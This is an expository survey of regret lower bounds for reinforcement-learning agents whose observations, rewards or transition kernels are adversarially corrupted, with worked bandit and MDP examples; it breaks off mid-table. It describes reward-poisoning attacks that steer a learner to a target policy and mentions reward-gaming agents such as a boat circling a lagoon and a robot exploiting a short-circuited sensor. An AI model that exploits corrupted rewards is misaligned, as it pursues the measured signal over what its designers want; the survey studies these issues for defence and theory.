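# Regret lower bounds for reinforcement-learning agents with adversarially corrupted observations

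## What does it mean to corrupt an agent's observations, and how is the damage measured?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent receives a report of its situation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Its regret is how much less reward it collects than a good decision rule would have collected from the start. A regret lower bound is a theorem that every learning method has at least a certain amount of regret in some environment.

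Most of these theorems assume that the agent receives accurate reports. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers settings where this assumption fails, such as botnets that search for an advertisement and then don't click on it, or competitors who post fake restaurant reviews. Sensors can also malfunction without malice, and the "adversary" in this literature means any source of false reports. Published bounds are hard to compare because papers define "corrupted" and "regret" differently.

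### The model and a small example

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines a version with S states and A actions that runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the agent takes an action, earns a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. These probabilities make up the transition kernel.

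Suppose a robot arm sorts items on a conveyor belt. The state is the colour of the item in front of it, red or blue, and the arm can push the item left or right. It earns 1 for pushing a red item left or a blue item right, and 0 otherwise. The next item is equally likely to be red or blue whatever the arm does, so the transition kernel is uniform. An episode is a shift of ten items (H = 10).

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state and at every step. Its value is its average total reward per episode. "Red left, blue right" has value 10, "always left" has value 5, and "red right, blue left" has value 0. The arm must learn from its rewards which colour goes where.

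### What the adversary falsifies

An adversary can corrupt the state report. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study what they call a state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary shows the agent a false state. The agent acts on this report, while the environment moves on from the true state. On the belt, the arm sees "blue" for a red item and pushes it right, which earns nothing because the item is red. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, stress that the adversary's strategy determines such reports, whereas a partially observable MDP produces them with fixed probabilities.

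The reward signal can also be corrupted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there. Its best-known example is a boat-racing agent that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and received a high observed reward while losing every race.

An attacker can also mislead the agent about how the whole environment behaves. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) proposes an attack in which the agent trains on a false transition kernel that the attacker draws at random before training begins. These categories overlap, because the attacker can carry out this attack by picking a random relabelling of the S states and applying it to every state report during training. The agent then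 estimates a scrambled kernel, and the attacker doesn't need to know the real one.

Corrupting an agent's observations differs from corrupting its environment. In a robust MDP, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be set to harm it. That suits a change in an object's mass or length better than it suits a faulty sensor. Tampering with the agent's actions also changes what really happens. On the belt, swapping the bins would be a real change of this kind, whereas misreporting a colour corrupts only the observation. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives a physical case of observation corruption, in which an attacker adds noise to the camera image of an object without moving the object.

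Lu and colleagues also let their attacker alter the training environment itself, for instance by changing how often the agent slips when it moves. Their bound still belongs with those for observation corruption, because the agent's policy is judged by the reward it earns in the true environment.

### When the reports are false

Suppose the adversary swaps the two colours in every report and leaves the rewards alone. If the swap lasts only through training, the arm learns to push items reported as red to the right. It keeps this rule when accurate reports return, and so sorts all ten items wrongly. If the swap starts only at deployment, the arm applies the correct rule it has learned to false reports and again sorts all ten wrongly. If the swap runs throughout, the arm learns the reversed rule and earns 10, so the most persistent of these attacks does no lasting harm.

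Lu and colleagues point out that an agent that knows about a deterministic attack may be able to work backwards from the false kernel to the true one, which is why their own attack is random.

Their attack is confined to training. The vector-quantization work instead assumes true states in training and false ones at test time. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) considers adversaries at both stages. Reward reports usually matter only in training because, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out, the reward function has no direct effect on how a trained policy performs. The exception is an agent that keeps adapting to its rewards after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies such agents under false rewards at test time. So whether the agent is still learning from the falsified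 signal probably matters more than whether the stage is called "training" or "deployment".

### What the adversary knows and may spend

Much of the work on this question uses bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K actions, or "arms", and sees a reward for it. The order in which the learner and the adversary move matters a great deal in this setting.

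Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, call an adversary weak if it fixes its corruption of every arm before the learner draws one, and strong if it acts after seeing the draw. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues is weak because it knows the probability of each arm but not which arm will be drawn. Other authors use "medium" or "oblivious" for weak, and "attack" or "targeted corruption" for strong.

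Di and Gu trace the strong adversary's advantage to a common estimation method. A learner divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, to correct for how seldom it tries the arm. If the probability is 0.01, one unit of corruption moves the estimate by 100. A weak adversary gains little from this, because the learner chooses the corrupted arm only about once in a hundred rounds. A strong adversary can wait until the learner chooses the arm and then use its budget.

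*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a second illustration, in which an adversary tries to make the best arm look bad. If the adversary acts after seeing which arm the learner pulls, it needs to corrupt rewards only in rounds where the learner pulls the best arm. Against some algorithms, the total corruption then grows no faster than the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. If the adversary must act before the learner chooses, it has to corrupt the best arm's reward in every round to have the same effect.

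The adversary also needs some limit, or the reports need carry no information at all. The limits in use are not interchangeable:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed set | Each false state must come from a set of permitted substitutes for the true one; the adversary may falsify every step | Zhang and colleagues |
| Corruption budget C, weak adversary | The sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward | Lykouris and colleagues |
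| Corruption budget C, strong adversary | The sum over rounds of the change to the pulled arm's reward | Wang and colleagues |
| Contamination rate η | The probability that any given reward report is false | *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* |
| Number of corrupt states | How many states outside a known safe set may have false rewards | Everitt and colleagues |
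| Expected cost | The average cost of showing one kernel in place of another, over many repetitions of the whole process | Lu and colleagues |

Two different budgets are both written C. A weak adversary's budget counts the corruption on its most heavily corrupted arm even when the learner pulls a different one, so the adversary can do less with the same C.

What the agent knows about the corruption also matters. Di and Gu tell their learner C in advance, while the main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues works without it. In Lu and colleagues' model, the agent knows the exact probabilities with which the attacker shows each false kernel. This makes their lower bound stronger, because it also applies to agents without that knowledge.

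### Cumulative regret and the value gap

Write V* for the value of the benchmark policy and V(t) for the value of the policy the agent uses in episode t. Cumulative regret over T episodes is the expected sum

Regret(T) = [V* − V(1)] + [V* − V(2)] + … + [V* − V(T)].

Regret adds up the reward the agent loses, relative to an optimal policy, while it learns. If the agent improves, these losses shrink and the total may grow only like √T. If the total grows in proportion to T, the agent's average loss does not approach zero.

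The value gap is the loss V* − V of one fixed policy, chosen after training, and does not involve T. The arm that trained on swapped colours has a value gap of 10 per shift, so it loses 10T over T shifts if nobody retrains it. Lu and colleagues use "regret" for a similar quantity, the value gap at the worst starting state, averaged over the possible true and false kernels. Their figure is not comparable to a cumulative bound of order √T, because it measures the loss per run of a finished policy rather than a running total.

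### Which policy is the agent compared with?

Now the adversary reports "red" for every item, in training and afterwards. The rewards are still true, so the arm can work out the last item's colour, but this doesn't help with the next item, whose colour is an independent coin toss. No policy that sees these reports can average more than 5 per shift, and "always left" achieves that average.

After 100 shifts the arm has earned about 500. The clean benchmark, the best policy that sees the true colours, would have earned 1,000, so regret against it is 500. The same-view benchmark, the best policy that sees only what the arm sees, would also have earned 500, so regret against it is zero, even though the arm and the adversary behaved the same way in both calculations.

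The two figures are linked by simple arithmetic. With a fixed reporting rule,

clean regret = same-view regret + T × (clean value − same-view value).

Learning can reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is the loss caused by the missing information. By contrast, when the adversary swaps colours only at deployment, the whole loss of 10 per shift is same-view regret, because a policy that reversed the labels would earn the full reward from the same reports.

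In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) bound the two terms separately in a setting with delayed observations and no adversary. Their algorithm's regret against the best policy with the same delay grows like √T. The second bound is on how far that policy falls short of the best policy with no delay. One more step of delay can sharply increase this shortfall. For any d shorter than the episode, they construct a case with two states and two actions where a delay of d steps causes no loss, but a delay of d + 1 steps gives every policy an even chance of missing the right action. A learner could have low regret against the best policy with the same delay in both cases.

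An adversary that adjusts to the agent complicates the same-view benchmark, because a different policy would have received different reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluate each policy against the adversary that is worst for that policy.

### True rewards or corrupted rewards

When the adversary falsifies rewards, a regret analysis must also specify whether the learner earns the corrupted reward or only observes it. Lykouris and colleagues assume it does both. Wang and colleagues, like Di and Gu, corrupt only the feedback and measure regret on the true rewards. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, suggests that the choice should depend on the application, with regret measured on the true losses if only the learner's observation is false.

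For weak corruption of bandit rewards, Ito notes that the two measures differ by at most 2C. Regret in one round is the difference between the rewards of two actions. If the adversary changes each reward by at most c, this difference changes by at most 2c, and these changes add up to at most 2C over all rounds.

Whether regret is measured on true or corrupted rewards matters little when C is small, but it can matter a lot when C is large. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so each arm appears to give 1 half the time and no learner can tell them apart. If each arm is equally likely to be the good one, the learner loses T/2 in true reward on average. Measured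 on corrupted rewards, both arms are equally good and the expected regret against either is zero. The expected corruption is T/2, so 2C is about T, which is the most any learner could lose.

The choice can also change how fast regret grows with C. Ito studies prediction with expert advice, where the learner sees the loss of all N options after every round and the best option leads the next by a gap Δ. The unavoidable regret is of order (log N)/Δ + √(C(log N)/Δ) when measured on the corrupted losses, and of order (log N)/Δ + C when measured on the true losses.

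The 2C rule assumes that each falsified reward affects only one round. It does not cover false state reports, because a false report can cause a wrong action that leaves the agent in worse states for the rest of the episode.

### What a lower bound claims

A typical lower bound means that for every algorithm, some environment and some adversary within its limits together cause at least a stated loss. For example, Wang and colleagues prove that for any bandit algorithm, some strong adversary with budget C can force regret of order KC, provided T is larger than KC. The adversary may depend on the algorithm. The theorem does not rule out small regret in most environments, or against most adversaries.

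An agent incurs some regret even when its observations are uncorrupted. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build a family of MDPs in which a single action, in one state and at one step, slightly raises the chance of reaching the only state that gives a reward. The agent has to search for that action, and they prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(H³SAT) on some MDP. A lower bound for corrupted observations therefore shows additional regret only where it exceeds this one.

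Everitt and colleagues prove a lower bound that the conveyor-belt example can illustrate. In one world, correct pushes earn 1 and the reward reports are accurate. In the other, wrong pushes earn 1 and the adversary reverses every reward report. The arm receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true earnings are x per shift in one world, they are 10 − x in the other. The best policy for each world earns 10 per shift, so the two losses add up to 10 and at least one of them is 5 or more. This holds for every algorithm and after any number of shifts.

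The argument also works if a coin toss picks the world. Every algorithm then loses 5 per shift on average, even one that knows the world was picked this way. Lu and colleagues' bound is of this type, with known probabilities for the true kernel and an attack that doesn't depend on what the agent does. An average loss of 5 means the loss is at least 5 in one of the two worlds, so a lower bound for a random environment also gives a worst-case bound. The belt example is simple because the observations are identical in both worlds. A limited adversary usually leaves some information about the true world in the observations, and the size of the unavoidable loss then depends on how much.

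## How does missing information force regret?

Most lower bounds rest on a quantitative version of the two-world argument from the conveyor-belt example, which also works when the worlds don't look exactly alike. Researchers build a set of environments that look similar but need different actions, then bound how well any learner can tell them apart after T rounds. For every round in which the learner must still partly guess, they add the gap Δ, the value lost by a wrong choice, to its regret.

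### How alike do two environments look?

Let P be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes in world A, and Q the distribution in world B. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the worlds look identical and 1 if they never produce the same observations. If the two worlds are equally likely, the best guess based on the observations picks the wrong world with probability (1 − TV(P, Q))/2.

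Total variation is awkward to calculate for a long series of observations. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is easier:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over observations x of P(x) · log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average strength of the evidence for P over Q when P is true. For n independent observations, it is n times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q by √(KL/2), with KL measured in natural logarithms.

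With more than two environments, measuring uncertainty directly is more convenient. The entropy of a random quantity X is the sum of P(x) · log[1/P(x)] over its possible values, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A choice among M equally likely environments has an entropy of log₂ M bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the entropy of X. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent definition, the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y given X and the overall distribution of Y.

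Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden bit, and an adversary flips the report of that bit with probability q. The report carries 1 bit of information at q = 0, about 0.007 bits at q = 0.45, and none at q = 0.5.

By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the observations can increase any of these measures. A learner's decision is a calculation on its observations, so it cannot distinguish two environments better than the observations themselves do. Corruption is also such a calculation if the adversary turns each true observation into a false one by a rule that is the same in every environment. The false observations then carry at most as much information about the environment as the true ones, and no algorithm can restore what is lost. But if the adversary knows the true environment and uses a different rule in each one, the false observations could reveal which environment the learner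 is in.

### Two environments: Le Cam's method

Suppose that whatever the learner decides, its losses in worlds A and B add up to at least 2s. If a fair coin picks the world, Le Cam's two-point method gives

expected loss ≥ s · (1 − TV(P, Q)).

The factor 1 − TV is the amount of probability the two distributions share. Observations in this part are equally likely in both worlds and lead to the same decision in both, so the learner loses at least s on average there. Chen and colleagues state a slightly weaker version, with s/2 in place of s. On the conveyor belt, the two losses added up to 10 and TV was 0, which gives the loss of 5 found earlier.

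Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, derives a version that uses the KL divergence. A test sees n independent observations and must decide whether they came from P or Q. The larger of its two error probabilities is at least the average of the two, and this average is at least half the overlap between the distributions of the full samples. Two standard inequalities, Cauchy-Schwarz and Jensen, show that the overlap is at least ½ · exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)). The larger error is therefore at least

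¼ · exp(−n · KL(P‖Q)).

For example, an arm might pay 1 with probability 0.55 in one world and 0.45 in the other, and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence per reward is about 0.02, so a test needs at least about 80 rewards to keep both errors below 5%. If an adversary flips each report with probability 0.45, the two probabilities become 0.505 and 0.495. The divergence falls to about 0.0002, and the test needs at least 8,000 reports. Shrinking the gap between the probabilities by a factor of 10 raises the number of reports needed by a factor of 100, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small gap.

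### A learner that chooses what to observe

Rogers's formula assumes that somebody hands the learner n independent observations. A bandit learner chooses which arm to try next from what it has already seen, so its observations are not independent. The KL divergence still adds up in a simple way:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over arms of (expected pulls of the arm in world A) × (KL divergence between the arm's reports in A and in B).

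The probability of a whole history is the product of the learner's probabilities of choosing each arm and the probabilities of the reports. The learner's choices depend only on the history so far, so their probabilities are the same in both worlds and cancel in the ratio P/Q. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

An arm that behaves identically in both worlds adds nothing to the total divergence, however often the learner pulls it. Lower bounds for K arms use this fact. In the first world, arm 1 is better than all the others by Δ. The learner has K − 1 other arms to check, so over T rounds it pulls at least one of them at most T/(K − 1) times on average. The second world is identical except that this neglected arm is the best by Δ. The total divergence is then of order Δ²T/K, so the learner cannot reliably tell the worlds apart if Δ is about √(K/T). In at least one world,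 it loses about Δ in a constant fraction of the rounds, and its regret is of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

### Worked example: flipped reward reports

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies a bandit problem in which the learner earns the true reward but sees only a randomised report of it. The simplest case has two arms and rewards of 0 or 1. In world A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ/2, and arm 2 does so with probability ½ − Δ/2. World B swaps these probabilities. In both worlds, an adversary flips each report with probability q, which the learner knows.

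An arm that pays 1 with probability μ produces a report of 1 with probability

μ(1 − q) + (1 − μ)q = q + (1 − 2q)μ.

The difference between the arms' reports is therefore only (1 − 2q)Δ. Each wrong pull still costs the full Δ.

With δ = (1 − 2q)Δ, the KL divergence between the two worlds is about 2δ² per report when δ is small. It is the same for both arms, so the total after T rounds is about 2Tδ² whichever arms the learner pulls. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most about δ√T.

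In every round, the arm the learner pulls is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so its losses in A and B add up to Δ. Le Cam's method with 2s = Δ gives an expected loss of at least (Δ/2)(1 − TV) in that round. The learner has seen less in earlier rounds than by the end, so the final TV covers all of them. Adding up the rounds gives

average regret over the two worlds ≥ (TΔ/2) · (1 − (1 − 2q)Δ√T), approximately.

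This holds for every Δ, so we can choose the gap that gives the largest bound. Each mistake adds little regret when the gap is small, and the learner soon detects a large gap. The bound is largest at Δ = 1/(2(1 − 2q)√T), where it equals √T/(8(1 − 2q)). When q is so close to ½ that this formula gives a gap above 1, setting Δ = 1 gives a bound of at least about T/4. The unavoidable regret is therefore at least on the order of min(T, √T/(1 − 2q)).

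For T = 10,000 the figures are:

| Flip probability q | Share of the gap still visible | Order of regret, ignoring constants | Hardest gap Δ in this proof | Bound with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 0.005 | about 12.5 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.05 | about 125 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10,000 (linear in T) | 1 | 5,000 |

At q = 0.5 every report is a fair coin toss, as in Gupta, Koren and Talwar's example of two arms whose rewards an adversary keeps swapping. Above 0.5 the problem gets easier again, because a learner that knows q can reverse every report, which at q = 1 undoes the corruption completely.

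This lower bound is tight up to constants. For q below ½, flipping preserves the order of the arms, so the learner can run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the reports as if they were rewards. The regret computed from the reports grows by δ with each wrong pull, and good algorithms keep it to order √T. The true regret grows by Δ = δ/(1 − 2q) with each wrong pull, so it is of order √T/(1 − 2q).

Gajane and colleagues analyse a fixed gap instead of the worst one. Their lower bound applies to algorithms whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, and they give two algorithms that match it. For symmetric flips and arms that give a reward about half the time, the bound is of order log T/(Δ(1 − 2q)²). Because 1 − 2q is squared, going from q = 0 to q = 0.45 eventually multiplies regret by 100, whereas the worst-case figure rises only tenfold. The worst-case figure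 rises less because the number of rounds is limited. With a gap of 0.005, even a learner that is wrong in all 10,000 rounds loses only 50, so the extra uncertainty can't multiply regret by 100 in that time.

The clean and same-view benchmarks are the same policy in this example, because "always pull the better arm" requires no observations. All the regret therefore comes from the agent not knowing which arm is better.

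The example depends on the flips following a known rule. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) treats contamination that follows no such rule, and shows that if the true gap between two arms is small enough relative to the contaminated share, the KL divergence between their reports can fall to zero, so more data doesn't help. An adversary can also remove all information for a limited time. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) give the example of an adversary that shifts every reward to zero for the first C rounds, which leaves the learner to guess.

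### Many environments: Fano's inequality

Two environments are often too few to show how hard a problem is. Fano's inequality handles a larger number. If one of M environments is true, each with equal probability, and the learner's observations carry I bits of information about which one, then

probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 environments, log₂ M is 10, so a learner whose observations carry 4 bits of information about the environment must guess wrong at least half the time. With two environments, the right-hand side is never above zero, so Le Cam's method is the better tool.

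Fano's inequality follows from the data-processing inequality. If the observations were independent of the environment, no guess could be right with probability above 1/M. Let p be the probability that the learner guesses right. By data processing, the mutual information is at least the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities p and 1/M. That divergence is at least p · log₂ M − 1 bits, which rearranges to an upper bound on p.

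Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, turn this into a regret bound. They take M candidate policies, any two of which differ in average reward by at least ε per round, and let the hidden quantity be the index of the best one. Regret, averaged over the possible environments, is then at least

(Tε/2) · [1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M].

With a larger ε, each mistake adds more regret, but the environments are also easier to tell apart, since the information gained over T rounds can grow like ε²T. Balancing these two effects gives regret of order √(KT) for a bandit with K arms, which matches the neglected-arm argument.

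Shufaro and colleagues also study an agent limited to R bits of information in total. Naming the best of K arms takes up to log₂ K bits. They prove that the worst-case average regret is at least of order √(KT · (log K)/R), and that it is linear in T if R = 0. With 16 arms, cutting the information from 4 bits to 1 doubles the bound. Their upper bound is higher by a factor of √(log K), so the exact tradeoff between information and regret remains open.

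A learner needs information to achieve low regret, but more information doesn't guarantee lower regret. Gu, Han and Qian (2025), in *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making*, study a bandit in which one arm beats all the others by a fixed margin. The mutual information grows linearly at first, then quadratically, then linearly again, and the best learner doesn't necessarily gather the most information. A proof based only on the amount of information may therefore underestimate the unavoidable regret.

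For a problem with many small unknowns, Assouad's method applies the two-environment argument to each unknown and adds up the losses. Suppose the conveyor belt carries S equally common colours, each with its own correct direction, and the adversary flips the reward reports. In T pushes, each colour appears about T/S times and adds regret of order √(T/S)/(1 − 2q), as long as that amount is below T/S. The total over all S colours is of order √(ST)/(1 − 2q).

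### Why an average is enough

The step from average loss to worst-case loss on the conveyor belt works for any random choice of environment. The probabilities used for this choice are called the prior, and the resulting average is the Bayesian regret. A worst-case guarantee concerns the minimax regret instead, which is the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in every environment at once. For any algorithm and any prior,

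regret in the worst environment ≥ average regret under the prior ≥ lowest average regret that any algorithm can achieve under that prior.

A lower bound on the last quantity is therefore a lower bound on minimax regret, with no further assumptions.

A poorly chosen prior gives a weak bound. In the flipped-reward example with q = 0.5, if world A has probability 0.9, the learner can always pull arm 1 and lose only 0.1Δ per round on average, compared with 0.5Δ when the worlds are equally likely. If world A is certain, the bound is zero.

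A Bayesian lower bound on minimax regret is often exact when it uses the hardest prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves that the minimax regret of an MDP equals the lowest Bayesian regret under the hardest prior if regret is bounded and there are finitely many states, actions and possible environments. The equality also holds for continuous problems if the set of environments is compact and regret varies continuously with the environment. The result resembles a theorem about two-player games, in that it makes no difference whether the agent commits to a randomised strategy first or the environment commits to a prior first.

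### Newer methods for interactive learners

Chen and colleagues point out that the classical form of Fano's method is poorly suited to interactive learning. It requires that no decision be good in more than one environment, which rarely holds in a rich class of problems. The mutual information is also hard to calculate, because it depends on everything the algorithm does over T rounds.

Their "interactive Fano method" replaces both requirements with a comparison. A learner run on "ghost data", drawn from a reference distribution that has no connection to the true environment, would do well by luck with some probability ρ. If the learner's real observations are close enough to the ghost data, on average over the prior, its real chance of doing well can't be much higher than ρ. Measuring closeness by KL divergence recovers Fano's method, and measuring it by total variation recovers Le Cam's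 and Assouad's methods.

The interactive Fano method also recovers bounds based on the decision-estimation coefficient, an earlier measure of how much a learner must lose on environments that its choices barely distinguish from a reference. That coefficient accounts for the loss from exploring but can miss the difficulty of estimating many unknowns. In a linear bandit, where the reward depends linearly on d features, it shows only that a learner needs at least on the order of d/ε² rounds to bring its loss down to ε. The Fano method gives the correct order, d²/ε².

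This framework lets the loss depend on the true environment, even when the learner never observes that loss, so it can model flipped reports. It assumes that each environment fixes the observation probabilities for every decision, and an adversary that reacts to the agent's past breaks this assumption. The lower bounds still apply to such an adversary, because it can also follow a fixed rule.

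## How much must an agent lose if its training observations hide which environment it is in?

In the conveyor belt example, two opposite worlds produced identical observations, so every learner lost at least half the available reward in one of them. If the adversary can falsify rewards arbitrarily, the same happens in a much wider class of environments.

### Unrestricted false rewards

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function for that state turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to a given class. A policy's worst-case regret is the largest difference, across all environments in the class, between the true reward that the best policy for that environment would collect over t steps and the true reward the agent's policy collects.

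Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy, every starting state and every t,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

A "policy" here may use the whole history of observations, so the theorem covers every learning algorithm.

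As on the conveyor belt, the proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r in the mirror image, and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards the same in both. An agent that earns G over t steps in the original therefore earns t − G in the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original and m the least. The best policy in the mirror image earns t − m, so the agent's two regrets are M − G and G − m. They add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem. On the belt, an arm that pushes at random loses 5 per shift in both environments, which is exactly the bound.

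Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower, so it observes the maximum reward there. If it stays in the shower, it does badly in the world where the shower reward is false, and if it bakes cakes instead, it does badly in the world where the cake reward is false and the shower is the best place to be.

### Does it help if only a few rewards are false?

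Some sensible agents can have high regret even when few states are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 states, at most two of which have false rewards. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that maximises observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After exploring, each settles in the state that looks best to it. But the same observations could come from an environment where only two states are corrupt, the chosen state has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Both agents can therefore lose 0.99 per step in the long run, and this holds for the Bayesian agent under almost any prior.

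A "quantilising" agent does better by picking a random state from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and staying there. With 100 states and a threshold of about 0.86, at least 14 states qualify and at most two of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues' bound then limits the long-run loss to about 0.26 per step.

The loss per step can fall to zero if the agent can learn a state's reward without being in that state, for instance by asking a person about the shower's reward while in the kitchen. If at most q states give corrupt information, the agent can learn each reward correctly by observing it from one state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2q states.

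This model puts no cost on falsifying rewards. When there is a cost, an attacker can't always steer a learner towards the policy it wants, even if the learner has no defences. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an attacker who wants a learner to adopt a particular target policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. Their environments are linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on features of the state and action. A low-cost attack changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy. A good learner deviates less and less often, so the attacker has to change fewer rewards as training continues.

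Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attacker can force a target policy with little total corruption only if some other linear reward function makes that policy strictly best in the states it visits, without changing the rewards it earns there. Solving a convex optimisation problem shows whether this condition holds. It fails, for example, if the target action's features are the average of two other actions' features, because under any linear reward function the action's value is then the average of theirs and can't beat both. Forcing a standard algorithm to take that action requires total corruption proportional to T. The learner may still be vulnerable, since the attacker might choose another target or only want to confuse it.

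### An attack on the transition kernel

Lu and colleagues consider an attacker whose only goal is to confuse the agent. The true transition kernel X is drawn at random from a finite list and stays the same through training and deployment. The attacker sees X and draws a false kernel Y from a distribution P(Y|X) that it chooses. The agent trains in an environment that behaves like Y throughout, then commits to a policy and earns its rewards under X. It knows the distribution of X and the attacker's P(Y|X), but not which X was drawn.

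Showing Y in place of X carries a penalty, and the attacker's average penalty may not exceed a budget B. Within this budget, the attacker chooses P(Y|X) to minimise the mutual information I(X; Y), because the agent could use that information. The same optimisation problem appears in rate-distortion theory, where the aim is to find the fewest bits a compressed message needs when the average penalty for its errors is limited.

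Lu and colleagues give a military example. Country B sends drones to find out whether country A has an air defence system with unlimited resources, before deciding how to launch a large attack. B thinks the chance is 50%. A tosses a coin to decide whether to defend against the drones. To follow the coin, A may have to leave the system switched off if it has one, or borrow one or use up its limited supplies if it doesn't. B sees a defence half the time in either case, so its estimate stays at 50%.

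The environments in this model have no final step. Instead, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward k steps in the future count for γᵏ of its size. Write V*(s) for the value of the optimal policy for X from starting state s, and V(s) for the value under X of the policy the agent chose after seeing Y. The regret is

R = average over X and Y of [the largest value of V*(s) − V(s) over all starting states s].

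The agent picks the policy that minimizes this average given Y, so R is the loss that remains even after the best available response to the attack.

### From a wrong guess to a lost reward

Lu and colleagues assume that each kernel has its own optimal policy, and that under each kernel every other policy loses at least Δ from some starting state. Let Pe be the lowest possible probability of misidentifying X from Y. Their theorem is

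R ≥ Δ · Pe.

The proof uses an imaginary observer who sees only the agent's final policy and guesses that X is the kernel for which that policy is optimal, or picks any kernel if there isn't one. No two kernels share an optimal policy, so the guess is wrong only if the policy is not optimal for X, in which case the agent loses at least Δ. The observer has no information about X beyond what the agent learned from Y, so the guess is wrong with probability at least Pe, and the average loss is at least Δ · Pe.

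The proof doesn't depend on how the agent trained or on how it chose its policy.

When the kernels are few, Pe is easy to calculate. The best guess is always the most probable kernel given Y, so Pe is 1 minus the sum, over every possible Y, of the largest joint probability p(X, Y). When there are too many kernels for this, or when only the mutual information is known, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on Pe. In the form that Lu and colleagues use in their theorem, with M kernels,

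H₂(Pe) + Pe · log₂ M ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H₂(Pe) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Pe.

### Two states and two kernels

Lu and colleagues describe a small environment in which all of this can be worked out by hand. It has states 0 and 1, actions a and b, and a discount factor of 0.9. Under kernel X₁, action a moves the agent to the other state and b keeps it where it is. Under X₂, the actions have the opposite effects. The reward depends on the move:

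| From | To 0 | To 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| State 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The best plan is to reach state 1 and stay there. Staying earns 0.95 per step, which is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. Starting from state 0, the plan is worth 0.15 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.7. Under X₁, the agent follows this plan by taking action a in state 0 and b in state 1. Under X₂, it takes b in state 0 and a in state 1.

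Suppose the two kernels are equally likely and the attacker picks Y by a coin toss that ignores X. The agent has four deterministic policies to choose from, and their losses from the worst starting state are:

| Action in state 0, state 1 | Loss under X₁ | Loss under X₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
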